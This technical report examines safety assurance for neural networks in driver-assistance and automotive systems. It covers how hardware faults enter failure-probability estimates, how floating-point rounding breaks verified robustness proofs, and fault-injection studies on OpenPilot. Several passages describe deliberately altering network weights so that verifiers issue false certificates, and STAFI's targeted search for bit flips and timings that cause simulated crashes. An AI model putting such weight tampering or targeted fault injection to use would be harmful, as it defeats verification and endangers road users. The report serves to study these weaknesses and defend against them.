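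### Adding the missing term

Let *p* be the model's error probability on a working platform, *q* the probability that a demand meets an active fault, and *h* the probability that the system gives a dangerous output when it does. Every demand either meets an active fault or does not, so

pfd = (1 − *q*)*p* + *qh*

This can also be written as *p* + *q*(*h* − *p*), which shows that faults increase the pfd whenever they make a dangerous output more likely. In this formula, *p* is the same whether or not faults are present elsewhere. If faults are more common on difficult demands, for example because crowded scenes overload the processor, engineers should measure *p* only on demands without a fault.

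Suppose the target is 0.0001 and the model's error probability is 0.00005, so the model on its own meets the target with a factor of two to spare. If one demand in 1,000 meets an active fault, and 10% of those demands end in a dangerous output, then

pfd = 0.999 × 0.00005 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00015

The system's failure probability exceeds its target by half. Retraining cannot fix this, because the faults alone contribute 0.0001, which would leave no margin even with a perfect network. The engineers have to make faults rarer or less harmful, as the table shows for the same model.

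| Demands that meet a fault (*q*) | Chance of a dangerous output (*h*) | pfd | Meets 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.00015 | No |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10% | Just under 0.0001 | Barely |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.00006 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.0000501 | Yes |

In the last row, the fault term is too small to matter. An author can justify leaving it out by showing that *qh* is small compared with the target. Field records of memory errors can help estimate *q*, and fault injection can help estimate *h*.

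In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) use a formula of the same form for a different problem. In their example, a network recognises stop signs on German roads, and the target is a probability of at most 0.002 that it misses a sign without giving a warning. The car may leave the tested conditions, for instance by crossing into France. They put the probability of this at 0.0005 and assume that the network then always fails. The tests must therefore demonstrate a failure rate of at most about 0.0015, instead of 0.002.

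Kläs and colleagues also account for wrong labels in the test data. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the number of missed signs in 100,000 test images has to be below 64 instead of 149. The calculation therefore covers some software faults, such as a script that attaches labels to the wrong images, but only if someone measures how many labels are wrong. It has no term for hardware faults.

Safety standards currently use numerical targets only for random faults, so applying such a target to a learned component risks using the same allowance twice. For example, if the target is 0.0001, the hardware team could show that faults contribute less than that, and the ML team could show that the model's error probability is also below it, but the probability of failure on demand (pfd) could still be almost 0.0002.

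### What 30,000 successful demands show

Developers can test a detector without assuming a prior distribution by running it on randomly chosen demands. If the pfd were 0.0001, the chance of *n* demands without a failure would be 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at *n* = 29,956, so about 30,000 demands without a failure support a target pfd of 0.0001 at 95% confidence. This classical confidence means that a system worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the system has a 95% probability of meeting the target.

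A failure probability of 0.0001 is a realistic target for critical equipment. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, report that it was the target for a hardwired secondary safety system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software-based primary system had a less strict target of 0.001.

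The result applies only to the platform tested. On a laboratory computer with no faults, the model above has a 22% chance of passing all 30,000 demands. On the car's platform, where scattered faults raise the pfd to 0.00015, the chance is about 1%. A pass in the laboratory therefore supports a claim about *p* but not about the pfd, which requires a test on the car's platform.

### Faults that persist

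The calculation also assumes that demands are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chance of failure on the next. A persistent fault breaks this assumption. If a memory cell is stuck, the same wrong weight affects every demand until someone repairs the computer.

Suppose one computer in 1,000 has a persistent fault and the others have none, instead of the faults being scattered. Across the fleet, one demand in 1,000 still occurs on a faulty computer, so the average pfd is still 0.00015. But if only one randomly chosen computer is tested, it will almost certainly have no fault.

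| Faults in the fleet | Average pfd | How the developers run 30,000 demands | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00005 | On one computer | 22% |
| Scattered over 1 demand in 1,000 | 0.00015 | On one computer | 1% |
| Persistent in 1 computer in 1,000 | 0.00015 | On one computer | 22% |
| Persistent in 1 computer in 1,000 | 0.00015 | Ten on each of 3,000 computers | 3% |

Running more demands on the same computer does not help, because it reveals nothing about the other computers. Spreading the same number of demands over 3,000 computers makes the test almost as stringent for persistent faults as it is for scattered ones. Developers who cannot obtain thousands of computers need other evidence about persistent faults, such as factory tests of each unit or regular memory checks.

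Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers believed dependence had a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but they called for further studies. Salako and Zhao then found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They used a model with two parameters, the pfd and the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every demand has the same outcome as the one before it, so a system with a pfd of 0.0001 has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

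Salako and Zhao let the assessor give this kind of clustering a nonzero probability, 5% in their example. As failure-free demands accumulate, the guaranteed confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes increasingly looks like a sign of clustering. One explanation they offer for such a run is that the procedure for judging the test results is wrong and misses failures. The faulty scoring script described earlier would have this effect.

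They assume no hardware faults, stating in a footnote that "only software failures are considered to cause system failure". However, their mathematics uses only the sequence of successes and failures, so it applies equally well to clusters of failures caused by hardware.

### Doubt about the assumption itself

An assessor may be unable to estimate *q* and *h* but still have an opinion on whether platform faults are negligible. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that they are and, if so, 99% confident that the system meets its target. The overall confidence is then at least

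0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405

or about 94%. It could be as high as 99%, because the system may meet its target even if faults are not negligible. But the argument gives no information about that case, so it guarantees only 94%. More evidence about the model cannot raise the guarantee above 95%, the confidence in the assumption. Anyone who needs 99% overall has to find better evidence about the platform.

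Zhao and colleagues express doubts about assumptions as 1 − θ. Doubt about the platform can be included there if all the later data come from the deployed platform, but if they come from a laboratory computer, CBI will give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, 26,600 demands raised the confidence from 90% to 99%. If part of the initial 10% doubt was about the car's memory, the calculation would remove most of that doubt too, although the test did not use the car's memory. The assessor should keep confidence in the platform separate and multiply by it at the end.

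A similar problem arises if an assessor takes ε from a proof about the model and ignores faults. With the values of *q* and *h* used above, faults raise the upper limit on the pfd from 0.00001 to about 0.00011, which is higher than the required 0.0001. The confidence guaranteed by the theorem is then zero, however many demands succeed. If faults are ten times rarer, the limit is about 0.00002, and reaching 95% confidence takes about 9,300 demands instead of 8,300.

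### What data from the field can add

A defender of the original argument can reply that operational data already include the faults. If a fleet records its failures in real use, the data include pedestrians missed because of a flipped bit as well as those missed at dusk, so there is no need to estimate *q* and *h* separately. This is a good reply for faults common enough to appear in the data, and it is an advantage of the second step in Zhao and colleagues' argument.

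It is much weaker for rare faults. Zhao, Salako and colleagues discuss a possible target of one fatal event per 10 billion miles for self-driving cars. Supporting that target at 95% confidence would take about 30 billion miles without a fatality. When they wrote, Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads. They also set a lower limit on the failure rate, at around 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect. CBI can therefore take hardware into account, but the limit does not affect the result when the data contain no failures, because CBI then assigns the good system a failure rate of ε.

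A systematic fault can also remain undetected despite a large amount of data. If a date-handling mistake affects the camera software only on 29 February, the whole fleet may drive for three years without revealing it, and then it will affect every car on the same day.

The data have to record failures accurately too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. If the car brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts may have to simulate it. Salako and Muhammad also found that assessors can become overconfident when logs record a failure without its type. In one comparison, an assessor who knew whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger needed about 1,000 times as many further successes to regain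 95% confidence as one who did not. These types do not separate platform faults from model errors. To separate them, engineers would also have to log the state of the computer.

Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. The same limit should apply when a manufacturer changes the processor or the library that runs the network, because *q* and *h* may change even if the weights stay the same. Hardware also ages, so reliable operation in the first year is only weak evidence of reliable operation in the tenth.

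Field data also arrive only after people have started to rely on the system. Zhao and colleagues suggest restricting how operators use a new system and relaxing the restrictions as evidence accumulates. For example, a manufacturer could start with a small fleet on quiet roads and expand it after enough failure-free driving. This limits the harm an unexpected fault can do, but the manufacturer still needs separate evidence about the platform to justify the first drive.

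## Robustness proofs that assume exact arithmetic

The robustness proofs in Zhao and colleagues' example cover every input in a small region around a known one, tested or not. However, most verification tools prove robustness for a mathematical function on real numbers, while the car's computer calculates with rounded ones. The network in the car can therefore break the guarantee of a correct proof, even when its hardware and code have no faults.

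### What a verifier proves

A classifier gives each possible label a score and answers with the highest-scoring one. Its margin is the score of that label minus the best score of any other. For a known input *x* and a chosen radius ε, a robustness verifier tries to prove that

for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε: margin(*x*′) > 0

The margin at *x*′ is calculated for the label the network gave *x*, so if the margin is positive at every *x*′ within ε of *x*, the network gives them all that label. Some verifiers measure distance by the largest change to any one pixel, and others use Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1 on the first measure, the proof covers every image in which no pixel's brightness has changed by more than 0.1.

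A robustness verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can also prove every true robustness claim, given enough time. Complete verification is slow, so many tools calculate outer bounds on the network's output scores. This is faster, but it sometimes fails to prove that a robust network is robust.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on the field's annual contest, in which seven tools competed. A correct result earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. If a tool reported an input that broke the property, the organisers checked it by running the network on that input with onnxruntime, a standard program. They had no such check for proofs. When tools disagreed, a proof counted as correct unless another tool had found a valid counterexample, so a proof that fails only because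 of rounding could still earn full points.

The contest supplies its networks in the ONNX file format. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) points out that the proof is therefore about the ONNX version, and that most publications implicitly assume it also holds for the original implementation. The paper calls the difference between the two versions the implementation gap.

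### Why the order of a sum matters

Machine-learning libraries usually store numbers in single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. This is enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but above that only for every second one. A computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 has to round the result, and the usual rule gives 16,777,216 again. So the order of the operations matters:

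(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Double precision, with 53 digits, gives 1 both times, but the same thing happens there with 2⁵³.

A neuron may add up hundreds or thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the platform. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the order varies because processors work in parallel, libraries choose between algorithms according to the workload, and some frameworks merge layers to save time. An ONNX file does not record the order. The format's documentation describes convolution, the main operation in many image networks, in a single sentence with no mathematical definition. A working group is now preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

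Suppose that in exact arithmetic a network gives "pedestrian" a score of 10.0000002 and "background" a score of 10. A verifier can correctly prove that "pedestrian" has the higher score. But single-precision numbers near 10 are about 0.00000095 apart, so the computer stores both scores as 10. If rounding in earlier layers has also raised the background score by one step, the network classifies the pedestrian as background.

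### An early demonstration

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can happen with ordinary trained networks. They trained two small ones, for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and used a complete verifier called MIPVerify. Their search had three steps:

1. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just prove the network robust around it.
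2. They used the verifier to find the image in that region where the margin was smallest.
3. They made tiny random changes to this second image, staying inside the region, until the real program gave a different answer.

The search covered 32 images from each dataset and five ways of calculating a convolution in the PyTorch library. All five gave wrong answers inside regions that the verifier had certified as safe.

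| Convolution method | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of them. In 18 cases the third step was unnecessary because the program already misclassified the image from the second step.

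Jia and Rinard argue that proving slightly more than necessary, for instance verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, does not guarantee robustness, because nobody has shown that the spare margin exceeds the rounding error, and some networks have much larger rounding errors than others. In practice, looser verifiers leave a larger margin. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard then built a network with unusual weights for which CROWN also gave a false proof.

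### Soundness for the deployed network

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network could produce, whatever order of operations its platform uses.

The short sum above is exactly 1, so a verifier that uses exact arithmetic gives 1 as both the lower and upper bound. These bounds are theoretically sound, but a single-precision computer can return 0. More accurate arithmetic in the verifier therefore does not help unless the deployed network uses it too.

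Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds them outwards. Szász and colleagues proved that this is practically sound if the verifier adds numbers in the same order and with the same precision as the platform that runs the network. If the platform may use any order, the limits can miss a possible result for some sums. A verifier could solve this by finding the order that gives the most extreme result, but simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find it. Szász and colleagues suspect that, in general, finding this order takes too much computation for large sums.

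One test of real tools used versions of a digit classifier altered so that their answers depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. These networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly on some platforms and only 0.11% on others. For one network, changing the batch size was enough to cause this difference. With the same library on a graphics processor, it scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at once.

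They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. Each altered network could misbehave on some platform, so a practically sound verifier should have certified none of the images.

| What the network's answers depended on | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest version | 0 of 10 |
| Order, intermediate version | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

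Every verifier failed at least twice. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the intermediate version to luck, because their theory shows that these methods give no guarantee.

Two of the rows need some caution. In the precision test, each network misbehaved at a precision the verifier was not using, so developers can avoid that failure by verifying at the precision they will deploy. The hardest order-dependent network did not misbehave on any of the eight platforms Szász and colleagues tried. They count it as a failure because some possible order would make the network misbehave, which is reasonable if nobody knows the platform's order but too strict if the developers have fixed that order. The intermediate version did misbehave on one real platform, and six configurations missed it.

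Szász and colleagues do not offer a fix. They expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the platform, and they expect the task to be much easier on a platform that always calculates in the same order.

### Verifying the code itself

One fix is to verify the program that will run, including its rounding. Software verifiers already do this for other C programs. Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight such verifiers in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), using 912 small C programs, from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program came with a property to check, and Manino and colleagues had already established whether it held, for example by trying every possible single-precision input.

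One of the programs calculates SoftSign, a function used in some networks and defined as *x*/(1 + |*x*|). In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 larger gives roughly 0.93749994. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing therefore doesn't hold for the program.

With 15 minutes per program, the verifiers gave the correct verdict 11% of the time on average, the wrong one 3% of the time, and no verdict otherwise. CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten unsafe programs safe. ESBMC solved 162 programs and made no mistakes.

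Network size was the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42% of the single-layer problems but only 3% of those about a set of control networks, and no verifier solved any about a set of networks that estimate probabilities. These networks have a few hundred neurons, while the best verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can handle networks with more than a million.

The verification tools also need checking. Manino and colleagues ran older versions of ESBMC and found up to 295 wrong verdicts from versions around 2022 and 2023. The cause was a coding mistake in one of ESBMC's algorithms that nobody found until an earlier edition of the researchers' test set came out. An assessor who relied on one of those versions would have made a false no-software-fault assumption about the verifier.

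### Adding rounding error to the certificate

Another repair keeps the proof about exact arithmetic and adds a limit on how far the real program's results can differ from the exact ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for a fast robustness check. A network's Lipschitz constant, *L*, limits how much its margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the margin at *x* is greater than *L*ε, it stays positive throughout the region.

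Rounding has no such constant, because two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still round to outputs a whole step apart. Murray therefore keeps *L* for the exact network and subtracts two allowances:

*m* − *L*ε − *E*₁ − *E*₂ > 0

Here *m* is the margin the computer calculates at *x*. *E*₁ bounds the difference between the calculated and exact margins at *x*, and *E*₂ bounds that difference anywhere in the region. Both bounds are necessary because the argument goes from the calculated margin at *x* to the exact one, uses *L* to bound the exact margin at another input, and then goes from that to the calculated margin there. If *m* is 0.50, *L*ε is 0.46, *E*₁ is 0.02 and *E*₂ is 0.03, the ordinary check passes but Murray's fails by 0.01.

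If each operation follows the standard rounding rules, the allowances cover any order of addition, which removes the difficulty that Szász and colleagues identified. Murray also shows how to reduce the allowances by running the network in double precision before deployment and measuring part of the difference. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for four of the six networks in the evaluation.

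| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Pictures of clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Small colour photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle-physics data | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |

The loss is small except on the photographs. Their input values are large compared with the radius being certified, so the rounding allowance uses up more of the margin. Murray found that network size was not the reason, since another network with the same design lost only 1.16 percentage points.

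After a preparatory calculation of at most a few minutes per network, each certificate takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. ERAN, an older tool that also accounts for rounding, took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and its share of images both certified and correctly classified often fell much more. On the photographs, that share fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray counted less rounding error for ERAN than occurs in practice.

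Murray's program works only for fully connected networks, and the theory excludes merged operations and special accelerator code. The theorems have machine-checked proofs, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. A safety case that used the program would still need evidence that this code is correct.

Claims of "floating-point soundness" can refer to rounding in the verifier's own calculations or in the network's. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, say it has this property. Murray cites PyRAT's method as a remedy for rounding in the verifier, but that does not by itself cover rounding when the network runs in the car.

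### Using integers

Developers can also avoid the problem by changing the network. Quantisation replaces its numbers with a small set of evenly spaced values, usually 8-bit integers. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total doesn't overflow. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 of them, far more than most neurons add. The verifier and the car can then compute exactly the same function.

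Jia and Rinard recommend this approach and describe a version for platforms that still use floating-point hardware. If the spacing between allowed values is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, the program can round each result to the nearest allowed value and remove the error completely.

However, the integer network differs from the original, so its accuracy may be lower and developers have to repeat their tests, as they did when the stop-sign detector moved to TensorFlow Lite. Cordeiro and colleagues add that integers need different verification methods from those in the leading tools. Specialised verifiers include QEBVerif, which bounds the error that quantisation introduces. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) continues the research on such bounds. A bound on quantisation error lets developers reuse some evidence about the original network,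 but verifying the integer network directly gives a simpler argument.

### Whether this is a fault

Whether a rounding difference counts as a fault depends on the specification. Almost every floating-point program has a systematic fault if it has to return exactly what the mathematical function returns. Engineers normally mean only that the program has to evaluate the network in single precision, and a program that does so has no such fault. The rounding is not a hardware fault either, because the processor follows its own specification when it rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216.

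On that reading, both no-fault assumptions are true, but the safety argument can still fail. The proof is about the exact function, the test results come from the network running on a laboratory computer, and the conclusion is about the network running in the car. These three functions differ slightly even without faults, so the safety case needs a further claim that the differences are too small to change any answer the argument relies on.

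Safety and verification teams may both overlook the difference between the exact arithmetic assumed in a proof and the arithmetic on the car's computer. A team working to ISO 26262 looks for malfunctions, and this difference isn't one. The verification team may regard its work as finished once it has a proof. Repeating the tests on the car's computer would reveal large differences, but only on the images tested, and the proof was valuable because it covered all the others. Aircraft certification, discussed below, has its own rules on how closely the deployed model must match the trained one.

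### Whether the differences are too small to matter

Many engineers would reply that rounding differences are tiny unless somebody builds a network to exploit them. Murray's experiments largely support this. On three normally trained networks, Murray searched around every certified test image, at the radius normally used for that network, for another image that the real program would classify differently, and found none. False certificates did exist for specially constructed inputs, but at radii of 0.000002 or less, while the normal radii were 0.141 to 0.3. Manino and colleagues found similarly small effects when they translated competition networks into C. Of 208 violations found by verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, all but two also occurred in the translated programs.

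The model's own weaknesses are a much larger problem than rounding. Murray's photograph classifier gives the wrong label to 42% of test images, and for at least a third of them an attacker can change its answer without exploiting rounding. A developer with limited time should work on those weaknesses first.

Jia and Rinard's results are a partial exception, because nobody had tampered with their networks. However, Jia and Rinard chose the inputs by darkening each image until the proof only just succeeded. A car's camera would rarely produce such an image by chance, and an attacker who could control the image so precisely would usually have easier ways to attack.

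The reply is weaker when the weights come from someone else. Murray altered the digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, which a normal test would not flag, and the exact-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found that 24 of these certificates were false. With a similarly altered photograph classifier, 370 were false (7.9% of those issued). The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss cases. Developers often start from weights that others have trained, as the developers of the BSI stop-sign detector did, so they cannot always rule out tampering.

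In half precision, which keeps 11 significant bits instead of the 24 in single precision, Murray found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in single precision. Neither Murray's method nor ERAN could certify any input in half precision. Processors designed for neural networks often use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats to save time and power. Developers who deploy these networks in half precision can still test them, but they have no proof that covers the deployed network. An unplanned precision mismatch also contributed to one of the 2025 faults in the service running Anthropic's Claude models, described later.

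## Memory errors in a driver-assistance network

A hardware fault can change a number by any amount, whereas rounding changes it by a tiny fraction of its size. Researchers have flipped bits in driver-assistance software to find out what happens when the no-hardware-fault assumption is false.

### How a bit flips

*An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) presents a method for tolerating bit flips caused by cosmic rays and alpha particles. A particle passing through a chip can leave enough electric charge in a memory cell to turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. In a logic circuit it causes a brief spike of current, which matters only if the circuit stores the result at that moment. Engineers call these soft errors because they leave the chip undamaged. Running memory at too low a voltage can also flip bits, and so can an attacker who repeatedly accesses neighbouring rows of memory.

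In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) distinguish three outcomes when a fault changes a value. Often nothing happens, because the program never uses the value or the effect disappears in later steps. Sometimes the program crashes or hangs, which a backup system can detect. In the third case, silent data corruption, the program finishes with a wrong output and gives no error signal. The researchers call silent corruption critical if it changes which objects the network detects, and tolerable if it changes the numbers in the output but not the objects detected.

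### Why the position of the bit matters

A single-precision weight has 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Its value is normally

(−1)ˢ × 2^(*e* − 127) × 1.*m*

Here *s* is the sign bit, *e* is the exponent read as a whole number, and *m* is the fraction bits, written after a binary point. For a weight of 0.5, *s* is 0, *e* is 126 and the fraction bits are all 0. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Changing its first digit to 1 adds 128, so *e* becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷.

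| Bit changed in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes most weights in a typical network. Flipping that bit therefore nearly always makes the weight enormous, infinite or an invalid number.

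An 8-bit integer weight has no exponent, so a single bit flip can move it by at most 128 of its 256 steps, or half its range. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, compared integer and floating-point formats by firing electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held the weights of image classifiers. One pulse destroyed almost all the accuracy of the 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point versions. The largest 8-bit network, VGG-11, still classified about 70% of images correctly. The pulses corrupted a broadly similar share of bits in each format, so the difference in accuracy came mainly from what the flipped bits encoded.

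### How STAFI chooses its faults

OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, works with more than 250 car models. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, while a human driver supervises. Its main network, Supercombo, predicts the lane lines, the position of the car ahead and the path to follow. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method they call STAFI to search this network for the bits that do the most harm when flipped.

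OpenPilot ran in a closed loop with the driving simulator CARLA, so it controlled a simulated car and the next camera image showed the result. Unlike a test on recorded images, this setup can show whether a small steering error grows from image to image or OpenPilot corrects it.

Trying every fault would take far too long. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, counted about 186 million bits in Supercombo's weights. There are about 2.9 billion ways to flip two bits of the same weight. STAFI narrows the search as follows:

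1. It gives each weight an importance score of (*g* × *w*)², where *w* is the weight and *g* measures how strongly a small change in it affects the error in the predicted path. Recorded drives supply the data.
2. It keeps the 100 weights with the highest scores.
3. The researchers choose a type of misbehaviour: speeding up, steering left, steering right, or speeding up while steering to one side.
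4. STAFI flips each candidate bit in turn, measures how far the predicted path moves in the chosen direction, and keeps the flip with the largest effect.
5. It repeats the fourth step to find a second bit.

The chosen bits were mostly exponent and sign bits, so the researchers left the lower 16 bits of each weight out of the search.

STAFI also controls when faults occur. One rule uses headway time, the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. If headway falls to a threshold such as 2.5 seconds and the gap is closing, STAFI activates the flips that make the car speed up. At 35 mph, a headway of 2.5 seconds is a gap of about 39 metres. Two similar rules activate the steering faults when the car is moving fast enough and already close to the edge of its lane.

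### The hazard rates

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues simulated four situations: a curved road, a lead car that slows down, a lead car that stops, and another car that cuts in. They ran each of the five types of misbehaviour 20 times in each situation, for a total of 400 simulations of up to a minute each. They counted two kinds of hazard: following too closely while going faster than the car ahead, and leaving the lane.

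The comparison methods flipped two bits chosen at random, either from the whole network or from its 50 or 20 most important weights. When the timing was random, the fault occurred between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive.

| Location of the flips | Timing | Following too closely | Leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Top 20 weights | Random | 3% | 1% |
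| STAFI's search | Random | 31% | 68% |
| Random | STAFI's rules | 0.5% | 1% |
| Top 20 weights | STAFI's rules | 1.5% | 1% |
| STAFI's search | STAFI's rules | 42.25% | 76% |

When STAFI selected both the location and the timing of the errors, 85.5% of the simulations ended in a collision. Location made most of the difference. The timing rules raised the rate of one hazard by 11 percentage points and the other by 8, and they shortened the average time before a hazard appeared from 6.5 seconds to 3.6.

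The researchers' headline result is that STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazards as the strongest comparison method. This ratio compares the sums of two hazard rates, 118.25% for STAFI and 4% for the other method, so a simulation with both hazards counts twice.

The comparison is also uneven because all the other methods flipped only sign bits. Two bits drawn at random from all the weights would include the highest exponent bit of a weight about 6% of the time, but STAFI's random baseline never did. When Schmedding and colleagues flipped pairs of bits in the 50 most important weights of the same network, 22.7% of their simulations had a hazard. With the corresponding method in the STAFI experiments, driving was no worse than without a fault. The driving situations differed, but the restriction to sign bits probably explains part of the gap. Some of STAFI's advantage therefore comes from flipping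 exponent bits, which a much simpler method could do too.

A newer OpenPilot version stores its weights in half precision, where flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768, compared with about 10³⁸ in single precision. STAFI still caused a car to follow too closely in 35% of simulations and to leave its lane in 50%, although this test used only two situations.

### What a search for harmful faults can establish

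A successful search proves that certain faults would be dangerous, so a developer can no longer argue that Supercombo tolerates every two-bit fault or that the rest of OpenPilot will always catch the resulting error. The search also identifies weights worth protecting.

The 85.5% collision rate means that the faults STAFI chooses usually cause a crash in the situations tested, if they happen. It does not estimate how often cars will have accidents, because STAFI chooses each fault and its timing to cause harm, while natural faults occur at random. Suppose a search finds five harmful pairs of bits. A random fault that flips two bits of one weight has about a 1 in 600 million chance of hitting one of those five pairs. There may be many other harmful pairs, but a search that stops at the worst ones cannot count them.

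Whether such faults can reach the network depends on the memory. The researchers flip two bits because common error-correcting memory corrects only one per word (typically 64 bits). But STAFI may take its two bits from different weights, and if those weights lie in different words, the memory would correct both flips. If both flips are in one word, the memory would detect them and report an error, so the harm in the simulations would follow only if the car kept using the corrupted weight. The results apply most directly to computers without error-correcting memory.

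### Random fault injection

Random fault injection is better for estimating frequency, because it takes a fair sample of faults from a stated population. It can estimate *h*, the chance that an active fault leads to a dangerous output, in the formula given earlier for the probability of failure on demand.

Schmedding and colleagues injected 1,000 random two-bit faults into OpenPilot, of which 2.6% led to a hazard and 0.1% to an accident. In 21.4% of the simulations, OpenPilot handed control back to the driver, usually because its planner could not find a workable path. The same kind of fault caused an accident 5.9% of the time in Learning by Cheating, a research system for fully automated driving that has no safety checks and no driver, and where every hazard became an accident. So *h* depends on the network, the rest of the vehicle, and whether somebody is ready to take over.

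Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, first injected 5,000 random faults into self-driving software from Nvidia and Baidu over several weeks and saw no safety hazard. About 2% of the single-bit faults changed a driving command, and the software recovered each time. With no hazards in 5,000 trials, the hazard rate for such faults is below about 0.06% at 95% confidence.

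They then used a statistical model of the vehicle to predict which faults would be harmful. In under four hours it selected 561 of the 98,400 faults listed, and 460 of those caused hazards in simulation, all in 68 of the 7,200 driving scenes. In one example, another car had changed lanes and cut the safety margin from 20 metres to 2 when a fault raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The two results concern different faults, so they do not conflict. The random faults changed bits in the processor, whereas the selected ones set a module's output to its highest or lowest value.

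Jha and colleagues give several reasons why random faults had so little effect. The software recalculates its outputs 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief error has little time to affect the car. It also combines data from several sensors and smooths its commands, and most driving situations can tolerate a mistake. Frequent recalculation helps much less against a corrupted weight, because every new calculation uses the same wrong value.

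### Radiation-beam tests

Simulated faults are only as realistic as the researcher's assumptions about faults. Engineers can avoid this limitation by putting a working processor in a neutron beam. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues did this with Nvidia graphics processors running object detectors, using beams hundreds of millions of times as intense as natural neutron radiation at sea level. Their experiments correspond to more than 380,000 years of normal operation.

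Engineers scale the result down with a simple formula:

natural error rate = (errors observed ÷ neutrons per cm²) × natural neutrons per cm² per hour

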